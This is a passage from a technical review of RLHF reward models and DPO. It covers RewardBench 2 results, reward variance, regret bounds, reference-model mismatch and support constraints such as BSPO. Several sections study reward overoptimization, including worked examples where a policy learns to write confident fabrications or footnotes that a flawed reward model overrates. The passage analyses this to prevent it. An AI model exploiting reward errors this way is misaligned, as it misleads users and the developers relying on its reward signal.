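*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark and tests how well its scores predict a reward model's performance in best-of-n sampling and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. The responses come from 20 language models, with some written by people. Most items pair one good response with three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy on them. The benchmark covers factuality, following precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally correct answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores in these six areas.

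Some of the bad responses are artificial. The team often produced factual errors by instructing a model to make subtle mistakes, and they produced off-topic answers by altering the question. They found that reward models had more trouble with errors that models made on their own. Just over half of the factuality items they assembled used instructed errors, so the benchmark is probably somewhat easier than judging real mistakes.

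For best-of-n sampling, the team used each of 113 reward models to pick one of 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open supervised model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came from seven standard tests of math, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it picked was 0.87. This is strong, but the reward models ranged from very bad to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. All the responses also came from one generator. The team had tried stronger generators, but they answered correctly so often that it made little difference which response was picked.

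Best-of-16 only selects from a model's ordinary outputs, and its KL divergence from that model is at most 1.84 nats, whereas PPO changes what the model outputs. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B SFT with β at 0.05, and averaged the scores over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a DPO version of the same model, trained on the preference data that most of the reward models used, scored 60.3.

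The table groups the runs by each reward model's starting model and feedback data. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs of responses from many models, judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets.

| Reward model's starting weights | Feedback data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 64.9–68.5 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
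| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, low-scoring models | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 1 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 72.1–72.6 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

The third row includes reward models deliberately trained on reversed preferences, and that group correctly receives low benchmark scores. Above that level, the scores no longer predict how good the trained policy will be. Benchmark scores for the nine runs in the first two rows range from 49.8 to 68.5, but the trained policies are all within 1.2 points of each other. The reward model with the lowest score in that range produced a slightly better policy than the one with the highest. The policies may be this close partly because the team reported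 each run's best checkpoint, which would hide any later decline from overoptimization.

The last three rows contain five reward models that scored well on the benchmark but produced disappointing policies. The highest-scoring reward model of all improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues tried a smaller β for these reward models, and the gap remained. They conclude that developers should adapt the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own policy rather than simply download the model. They also found that other benchmarks predicted the PPO results no better.

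*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a closer link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it. The researchers used nine top reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies from Chatbot Arena users. Their measurements of the reward models correlated with the policies' ratings at up to 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error.

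Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories was the most useful predictor, with a correlation of 0.80, higher than for average accuracy. The team suggest that training can exploit any weak area. However, the benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from Chatbot Arena. This match probably helped the benchmark predict training results, and a developer working on another task wouldn't have it. The team caution that they tested only one starting model and only DPO.

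### What the mismatched runs show

The Llama-based run with the Tulu mix is evidence against reading the weak PPO results as proof that a mismatch between μ and π_ref ruins training. This run uses the same feedback data as the second row of the table, so μ is the same, and π_ref is also unchanged. Only the reward model's starting weights differ, yet the policy scored 56.4 instead of roughly 60. The scores differ even though the two sets of starting weights, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were trained from the same pretrained model.

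Starting weights affect how a reward model generalizes from its data. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models from many different base models on one small dataset and found large differences in performance. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank responses from the model they started from, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do, even when trained on the same data. This tendency could contribute to the weak results, but it was small and nobody has shown that it caused them.

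The best-of-16 results make the Llama-based runs harder to explain. The three reward models used in those runs were the best of the 17 at choosing among responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was also the starting policy for PPO. They could therefore rank its ordinary outputs well, at least on the prompts in those tests. The problem arose on the PPO prompts, on outputs further from the starting policy, or in the optimization itself.

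The two runs with only Skywork data change μ, but they also change almost everything else about the data. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts, which came from the Tulu mix. The responses, the judges and the number of pairs also differ. The Tulu mix includes responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, so losing those responses might explain the drop equally well. The first row of the table shows that adding Skywork data to the Tulu mix does no harm, so the drop seems to come from leaving out relevant data.

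Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Chasing the Tail*, using medical questions. They held the prompts, the judge and the reward model's starting weights fixed and changed only which model wrote the responses. The response pairs came from either Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they were about to train, or the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labeled the pairs, and every reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4.1 also judged the final policies against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model being trained.

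| Responses in the feedback data | Win rate after training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| The policy's starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

This is the most direct evidence here that a mismatch between μ and π_ref hurts training. With the mismatch, the gain in win rate was about a quarter smaller, and the gain on HealthBench, an expert-designed medical benchmark, was about a fifth smaller. With 1,000 test questions, sampling error on the difference in win rate is about 2 points, so a gap of 4.4 points is suggestive but not conclusive. The Gemini responses were also better, and perhaps harder to tell apart, so the gap may reflect their quality as well as their source.

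Combining both sources gave the highest win rate but no further gain on HealthBench. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features from the Gemini pairs that a language model judge rates highly. The combined set had twice as many pairs, which could also have helped.

### Why a reward model can suit one policy and not another

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve wrong rankings. Policy gradient methods such as PPO compare the scores of the responses they sample. If the scores are nearly equal, the algorithm has little reason to favor any of them, and training slows down. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

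(reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. The result applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 to answers that show their working and 0 to those that don't. If a policy shows its working half the time, the reward variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another policy does so 99% of the time, the variance is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The reward model's accuracy on any benchmark is the same in both cases, but the lower bound on training time is about three times as long for the second policy. That policy might still have plenty to learn, such as getting the working right, but this reward model would provide almost no signal for it.

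For any initial policy, Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but trains the policy arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one very good response a much higher score than the others. They also construct cases with two reward models and two policies, where each reward model works well for one policy and badly for the other. These last results assume that each response has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a real language model.

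The experiments with Pythia support the theory. Alongside the five reward models described above, the team tested ArmoRM and a compressed version of it, which ranks responses the same way but with smaller differences between scores. Over the first pass through the training prompts, gold reward rose much more slowly with the compressed version than with less accurate reward models. Across the five reward models and the compressed version, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. The exact values mean little because there are only six cases, one of which was built to make accuracy look uninformative.

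Longer training favors accurate reward models, because inaccurate ones with high variance reached their limit sooner, and the gold reward sometimes fell afterward. The comparison of the five reward models also can't show whether variance or accuracy matters more, because training on more of the policy's own pairs raised both. Reward variance was 0.63 for the reward model trained only on the policy's own pairs and 0.31 for the one trained on none of them.

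In a further experiment, the team used four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest gain in gold reward.

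In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found a similar problem outside language models. They reused learned rewards in simple control tasks to train new policies from random starting weights, and found failures that don't appear when researchers only check the policy trained alongside the reward.

Low reward variance could also explain the weak results with Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2*, but Malik and colleagues did not report the variance. Developers can measure it before training, without new labels, by using the reward model to score several samples from the reference policy on each prompt. Low variance suggests that training will be slow, but high variance isn't necessarily good, because large errors in the reward model also raise it.

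### Low test error with high regret

A reward model with excellent test results can still lead to a bad policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) relate a reward model's expected error on its data distribution to the regret of the resulting policy, meaning how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions under which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

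For example, suppose one response in 1,000 in the test data is a confident fabrication with a true reward of 0, which the reward model scores at 1. All other responses have a true reward of 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The reward model's average test error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward writes only fabrications, so its regret is 0.9. To rule this out, the average error would have to be small compared with the frequency of the rarest harmful response, which for a language model can be too low to measure.

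Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist even when training penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy. In the example, the optimal policy writes fabrications 96% of the time if the reference policy matches the test data and β is 0.01.

The theoretical part of *Chasing the Tail* shows that a reward model's mistakes among the best responses do the most harm, and these mistakes don't have to involve rare fabrications. Suppose the true quality of each of the reference policy's responses to a prompt equals its percentile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If the reward model scores each response at its true quality and β is 0.1, the top tenth of responses makes up 63% of the optimal policy's output and the bottom half less than 1%.

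Suppose a reward model ranks the bottom 80% of the reference policy's responses correctly and places the top 20% above them, but in reverse order. It misorders a pair only when both responses are in the top 20%, which happens for 4% of random pairs, so its accuracy is 96% even on the reference policy's own responses.

| β | KL from the reference (nats) | Mean quality, correct reward model | Mean quality, top fifth reversed |
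|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.075 | 1.6 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The last column rises and then falls, as in overoptimization, while the learned reward keeps rising as it would with a correct reward model. Zhang and colleagues also find the opposite case, in which a reward model that correctly ranks only the top 10% of responses trains a policy almost as well as a perfect reward model does at a moderate KL. Benchmarks that compare a good response with flawed ones mostly test whether a reward model can reject bad responses, but a policy that already avoids obvious mistakes needs a reward model that can rank good responses against each other.

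### Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs

The most informative check is to collect preference labels on the current policy's responses. At a few points during training, developers can sample responses to the training prompts from both the current policy and the reference, ask raters which they prefer, and compare the current policy's win rate with the rate the reward model predicts. If the reward model predicts 80% and raters choose the current policy 60% of the time, much of the apparent gain is error. With 200 comparisons the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

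Pairs of responses from the current policy test whether the reward model can still guide further training. Accuracy on these pairs will usually be lower than on a benchmark. Part of the drop is harmless, because people also agree less often when both responses come from one policy, as Stiennon and colleagues found. Rater agreement on the same pairs is therefore a fairer standard than benchmark accuracy. Some of the pairs should come from the policy's highest-scoring samples, since errors among the best responses matter most.

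Math problems allow this check on a much larger scale, because researchers can use an answer key to label every response automatically. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using a judge that estimates, without seeing the key, the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from four other models and then froze it. They used the key to label all 25,600 responses that the policy wrote during training.

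On the full set of training problems, the judge's average estimate of the policy's accuracy stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true value through all 100 steps. The trained policy scored 76.8% on a held-out math test, up from 72.2% and almost equal to the 76.9% from training on the answer key. The judge was not trained on answers from this policy, so this is another case of a reward that generalized to new responses.

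Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained the same starting model on only the 1,758 problems it usually failed. The judge was overconfident on these problems. On average it estimated the policy's accuracy at 28%, when the true figure was 17%, and it recognized only 65% of the correct answers. But it still usually scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, and the policy improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% using the answer key, a difference within the margin of error. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, and they trained only on math. But the labels exposed a problem that the original calibration data had not, and the researchers suggest that about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems would be enough to recalibrate the judge.

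## Direct preference optimization on responses from other models

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy is itself the reward model, so developers can't test a separate reward model on the policy's responses and replace it if it does badly. DPO also never samples from the policy during training, so the policy learns only from the stored preference pairs. If other models wrote the responses in those pairs, the loss can reach its minimum even though the policy's own typical responses have never been judged.

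### The reward inside the policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the closed-form optimum, in which the policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the policy's implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward. Putting the implicit reward into the usual reward model loss gives

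loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

In DPO, the reference is both the model from which the KL penalty in the underlying objective measures distance and the baseline for the implicit reward, which is zero when the policy and the reference give a response the same probability. Replacing the reference therefore changes every reward in DPO, whereas in PPO it doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

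For each pair, a gradient step raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), both in proportion to β times a weight. The weight is σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), so it is larger when y_l has the higher implicit reward. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the weight is 0.5. If β = 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of y_w and halved that of y_l, the rewards are 0.069 and −0.069, and the weight has fallen only to 0.465. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the ratio of y_w's probability to y_l's would have to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

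### What the stored pairs leave undetermined

A language model can compute the probability of text it would almost never write, so DPO can run on responses from any model. But the loss depends only on how much the policy's odds between the two responses in a pair have changed from the reference model's, so it doesn't determine how often the policy should write either one.

Suppose other models wrote responses A and B, and raters prefer A 75% of the time. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.1%. With β = 0.1, the loss is at its minimum when A is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as B. All three policies in the table achieve this. The reference policy would write response D once in a billion samples.

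| Policy | A | The reference's usual responses | D | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops writing B | 0.1% | 99.9% | About 0 | 0.001 |
| Nearly always writes A | 99.998% | About 0 | About 0 | 6.9 |
| Nearly always writes D | 1% | About 0 | 99% | 20.5 |

The policy that training reaches depends on the network and the optimizer. Song and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO made both the preferred and rejected responses less likely, which means responses outside the data became more likely.

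Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, points out that the loss also does not use the response the reference itself would give. Sun generates that response by choosing the most probable token at each step, and lowers its probability whenever the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following judged by a language model, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4%. No rater judged the penalized response, so the method can also discourage good answers. Sun leaves open how to tell when this happens.

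### Fine-tuning the reference on preferred responses

The standard method in *Direct Preference Optimization* samples both responses from the reference policy, but the paper notes that developers would rather reuse public datasets. It recommends using the supervised model that generated the data as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, it recommends that developers fine-tune their own model on the preferred responses and use that as the reference, which it says "helps mitigate the distribution shift" between the original model and the substitute.

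The team followed this advice for 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unknown language model. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and then ran DPO. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy's answers better than the preferred answers in the test set, and the policy did about as well as choosing the best of 128 samples with a reward model. For summarization, they used an existing supervised model and described the comparisons as samples from a different but similarly trained one. Stiennon and colleagues' data also included summaries by Reddit users and PPO policies, so the match was looser than this description suggests.

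In principle, the advice can fix much of the mismatch between μ and π_ref. Each pair has two responses and one winner, so if both are independent draws from μ, a response's share of the winners is at most twice its share of all responses. A reference that perfectly matched the distribution of preferred responses would therefore have a density ratio to μ of at most 2.

Actual fine-tuning can fall well short of this. It rewards the model for making the preferred responses likely but barely penalizes it for still writing other things. If a model matches the preferred responses 95% of the time and otherwise writes in an old style that never appears in the data, its loss is only 0.05 nats above the minimum, yet the density ratio for the old style is still infinite. Fine-tuning also adds no judgments. If the data contain no answers with footnotes, a better-matched reference may write fewer of them,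 but there is still no evidence about whether they are good. Fine-tuning also doesn't stop DPO from later moving the policy toward responses outside the data.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how the reference model affects DPO on SafeRLHF, a public dataset of comparisons labeled for safety and helpfulness. Their first reference was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, an unrelated instruction dataset. They then fine-tuned that model on the safe responses in SafeRLHF and repeated DPO with the result as the reference.

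| Training | Reference | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Alpaca model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | The Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | Fine-tuned on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, one round on the model's own samples | Fine-tuned on safe responses | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| PPO | The Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Fine-tuned on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

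The better-matched reference raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. Part of that gain may reflect a safer starting point, because a supervised model that appears to be the same reference scores 52.1% elsewhere in the paper, 10.5 points above the Alpaca model. Using the model's own samples helped further, but a reward model labeled those samples, so the labels changed as well as the responses.

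Another problem with the data was pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. When Xu and colleagues removed these pairs, DPO with the fine-tuned reference reached 95.8% without any new samples. DPO can therefore learn a fairly simple distinction from other models' responses if the pairs show it clearly. It learned much less about helpfulness, scoring −2.86.

The same team found a worse failure in competitive programming, where they used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter code model on correct and incorrect programs from a dataset. The supervised model had solved 15.2% of the test problems, but after DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. When they ran DPO on the model's own programs, using correct ones from the dataset for problems where the model had produced none, it solved 3.2%. With PPO it solved 22.4%. Mismatched pairs can't be the whole explanation,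 because DPO still did worse than the supervised model when most of the samples were the model's own.

### The need for global coverage

Xu and colleagues illustrate the underlying weakness with three possible responses. The reference policy generates y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never generates y₃, and the preference data has a single comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. Any policy that never generates y₂ minimizes the DPO loss, including one that generates y₃ 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so the probability of y₃ stays at zero.

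Song and colleagues object that this example requires raters to prefer y₁ with certainty, which the Bradley–Terry model allows only if rewards are unbounded. They construct a stronger counterexample in which the implicit reward is accurate on every response the reference policy generates. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are equally good, with a true reward of 0, and β is 0.1. A policy that generates each of them 45.2% of the time gives both an implicit reward of −0.01. The two rewards are correctly equal, and their mean squared error is 0.0001. But the remaining 9.5% of the policy's outputs are y₃, which the reference never generates, so the KL is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity. At β = 0.01, a policy with the same error could generate y₃ 63% of the time.

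Real language models give almost every text nonzero probability, so the KL would usually be finite. If the reference produced y₃ once in ten billion samples, the KL in the first case would be about 1.9 nats. The loss on pairs of y₁ and y₂ would still be at its minimum, so a developer could not tell from the loss that a tenth of the outputs were new.

Song and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, meaning a constant C that satisfies

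π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π, prompt x and response y

For any given response, some policy always writes it, so the reference must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. Under this condition, DPO provably falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference's responses. PPO-style training needs only KL-ball coverage, provided the reward model's scores are bounded.

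The guarantee is almost meaningless for language models because C must be at least as large as the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²²⁵ texts of 48 tokens. The necessity result is for the worst case, so it shows that DPO can fail without global coverage, not that it usually does.

In practice, the outcome depends on how the model generalizes. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the comparisons covered only 50 of the responses. DPO correctly made the best response more likely, although it was not among those 50, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In another simulation, each of 500 responses had its own separate parameter, and the comparisons covered half of the responses. DPO made the other half more likely on average, although the data contained no information about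 their quality. Language models share parameters across responses, so they are closer to the first simulation, but they are not guaranteed to generalize correctly.

These proofs assume that μ and π_ref are the same. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where they differ and nobody can compute μ, as with UltraFeedback. In that case, DPO's guarantee requires the feedback data to cover every policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues trained several models with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that the win rate against the initial model rose over the first few epochs, then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one.

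Their alternative trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data. It then gives a response high probability only if all the policies do, so it has little effect if one policy happens to give an unfamiliar response high probability. They prove that the data then need to cover only the policy being compared against, not all policies. The proof treats every response separately, and its error bound grows with the number of possible responses, so it doesn't extend to real language models. In experiments, the method won 76.1% of comparisons with the initial Llama model, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two methods whose guarantees require knowing μ at least approximately.

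### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose a more direct repair, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which restores the KL term that DPO leaves out. It minimizes

DPO loss + λ KL(π‖π_ref)

Each training step computes the DPO loss on stored pairs. It also samples new responses from the current policy and uses their log ratios to estimate and reduce the KL. The new responses need no labels or reward model. In theory, an exact limit on the KL gives DPO the same kind of guarantee as PPO under KL-ball coverage.

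The team compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 judging the results against human-written ones. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

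HyPO lowered the KL substantially at both model sizes. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, because the smaller model's results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. But HyPO also penalized long responses in that experiment, so the KL term may not account for the whole gain. Training also took 18 hours instead of 3.

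HyPO prevents the failure in the counterexample, where the KL is infinite, but it doesn't solve the mismatch between μ and π_ref. In the example with responses A and B, the added penalty favors the policy that stops writing B and otherwise stays almost the same. That policy would still write the reference's usual responses 99.9% of the time, and no rater compared any of those. A larger λ would keep the policy closer to the reference.

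HyPO also did worse than published PPO results on the summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately trained reward model may generalize better than the implicit one.

### Why the implicit reward transfers less well

In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, ordinary reward models usually did better than DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar data, which supports that suggestion. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models, then tested them on paraphrased and translated responses and on math and code.

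The implicit reward was less accurate when the wording changed, but it did as well as or better than the ordinary reward model on math and code. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which can be similar for two answers that say the same thing. The implicit reward instead sums log ratios for the particular tokens in the response. Razin and colleagues show that raising it for one response may leave it unchanged, or lower it, for another that says the same thing in different words.

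They also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. They trained a small model to recognize routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model generated no valid routes.

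This sensitivity to wording is especially concerning when the pairs come from other models. Two models often give much the same answer in different words, so some of what DPO learns from another model's phrasing may not carry over to the policy's own. However, the implicit reward may not do worse under every kind of shift, given the results on math and code.

### When the reference prefers the rejected response

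Even if raters have judged exactly the right responses, the reference can give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such pairs pessimistic. This problem differs from missing coverage, because the data contains both responses and the raters' preference between them. It can occur even when the reference wrote both responses. If the reference's probabilities were unrelated to quality, about half of all pairs would be pessimistic.

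Let Δ_π be log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and let Δ_ref be the same difference for the reference. DPO's gradient weight is σ(−β(Δ_π − Δ_ref)). Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_π = −1. The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, but the weight is only 0.12 because Δ_π is already 2 higher than Δ_ref. They call this premature satisfaction. To fix it, they replace Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight to 0.73. They call the method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO and uses no fresh samples.

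The effect is weaker at the values of β they used in training, 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the same pair would have a weight of 0.45 under DPO, so little of the learning signal is lost unless the differences are much larger. The differences can be that large because each is a sum over all the tokens in two long responses.

The optimum of the original objective is also sometimes a policy that still favors the rejected response. In the first worked example of KL-regularized training, the exact optimum at β = 1 produced the higher-scoring response only 23% of the time. Setting Δ_ref to zero gives the raters' preferences more influence but holds the policy less closely to the reference.

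A better reference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. About 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were still pessimistic when the reference was a Llama 3 model that had already been through preference training. With only the loss changed, the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability in 60.4% of pairs under Hybrid-DPO, compared with 55.9% under DPO. Hybrid-DPO also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO.

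Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across their main benchmarks, but those runs added a stronger reference and a fixed margin that the policy had to exceed. Without those additions, roughly half the gain in their Llama experiments remained. They acknowledge that the method may amplify labeling errors. If the reference favors the rejected response because the rater chose wrongly, ordinary DPO reduces that pair's influence as training proceeds, while Hybrid-DPO keeps pushing the policy toward the worse answer.

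## Penalizing departure from the feedback data instead of the reference

A reward model learns from μ, the distribution of responses that raters judged, so penalizing departure from μ should keep the policy where the reward model is accurate more reliably than penalizing departure from the reference. Developers often can't compute probabilities under μ, but they can estimate them by training a language model on the feedback responses. A KL penalty based on that estimate would push the policy to imitate the whole dataset, including its bad responses. A support constraint instead keeps the policy from producing responses that the dataset almost never contains, without restricting how it chooses among the rest.

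### Matching a distribution and staying within its support

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, illustrate the difference with a behavior policy that acts almost at random. Its log covers every action well, so an algorithm could learn from it which actions are best. But a policy that has to match the distribution of logged actions must also act almost at random. They propose this constraint instead:

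π(a|s) = 0 whenever μ(a|s) < ε

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and ε is a small threshold. Above the threshold, the policy can assign any probabilities.

Suppose the feedback data contain 1,000 kinds of response to a prompt in equal numbers. A policy that always writes the best kind has a KL from the data of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even though raters have judged many similar responses. Another policy copies the data, except that 1% of its outputs are of a kind that makes up one in a million responses in the data. Its KL is only 0.08 nats. A support constraint with ε at one in 100,000 allows the first policy and forbids the second.

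Kumar and colleagues prove an error bound with two terms. One grows as the permitted policies get further from the data, and the other measures the error the constraint adds by excluding good policies. Raising ε shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

They tested the idea on simulated robots. Because they couldn't compute the support, they compared small samples of actions from the policy and the log using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. With few samples, it behaves roughly like a support constraint. On data from a partly trained policy, this method worked better than even a hand-tuned KL constraint. The KL constraint did well when the logged actions were already close to optimal, since imitating them was then a good strategy. The KL method that Jaques and colleagues had used for chatbots usually did no better than copying the log.

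Unlike in RLHF, the errors in these experiments start in the algorithm's own value estimates. The algorithm estimates an action's value from its estimates for later actions, so a mistake about an action missing from the log spreads to other actions. Even with the support constraint, performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

### A support constraint on tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, apply a support constraint to RLHF one token at a time. They call the method Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). Instead of replacing the language model's next-token output layer with one that produces a score, Dai and colleagues keep both layers and train them together:

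loss = reward model loss − 0.01 × average of log μ̂(a|s)

Here s is the prompt and the text so far, a is the next token, and μ̂(a|s) is the network's estimate of how often the feedback data continue s with a. The combined network predicted preferences about as accurately as an ordinary reward model of the same size.

During reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates Q(s,a), the reward it expects if the policy writes a after s and then continues as usual. The standard way to update this estimate is called the Bellman operator. BSPO changes it for unsupported tokens:

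Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ × average of Q(s′,a′), if μ̂(a|s) > 0

Q(s,a) ← Q_min, otherwise

In the first line, s′ is the text after adding a, the average is over the policy's choice of the following token a′, and γ is the discount factor. The reward r is zero until the response ends. Q_min is the lowest value any token could have.

Taken literally, the second line would never apply, because a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability. Dai and colleagues therefore count a token as unsupported if μ̂ is at most 10⁻⁴, and they use −15 as the minimum value. Thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ all worked. Training progressed more slowly at 10⁻³, probably because the threshold excluded ordinary tokens, and at 10⁻⁷, probably because it allowed unfamiliar ones.

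The footnote example shows what this adds to a KL penalty. Footnoted answers made up one in 10,000 responses in the data but 5% of the reference policy's, so a KL penalty did little to discourage them. If a footnote marker could appear at any of 100 positions, its probability in the data at each position would be about one in a million, far below the threshold. Suppose the policy has just finished a sentence and, as before, the reward model overrates footnoted answers by 5.

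| Next token | μ̂ | Policy's probability | Ordinary value | Value under BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of response | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "However" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Footnote marker | 0.000001 | 0.2 | 6.0 | −15 |

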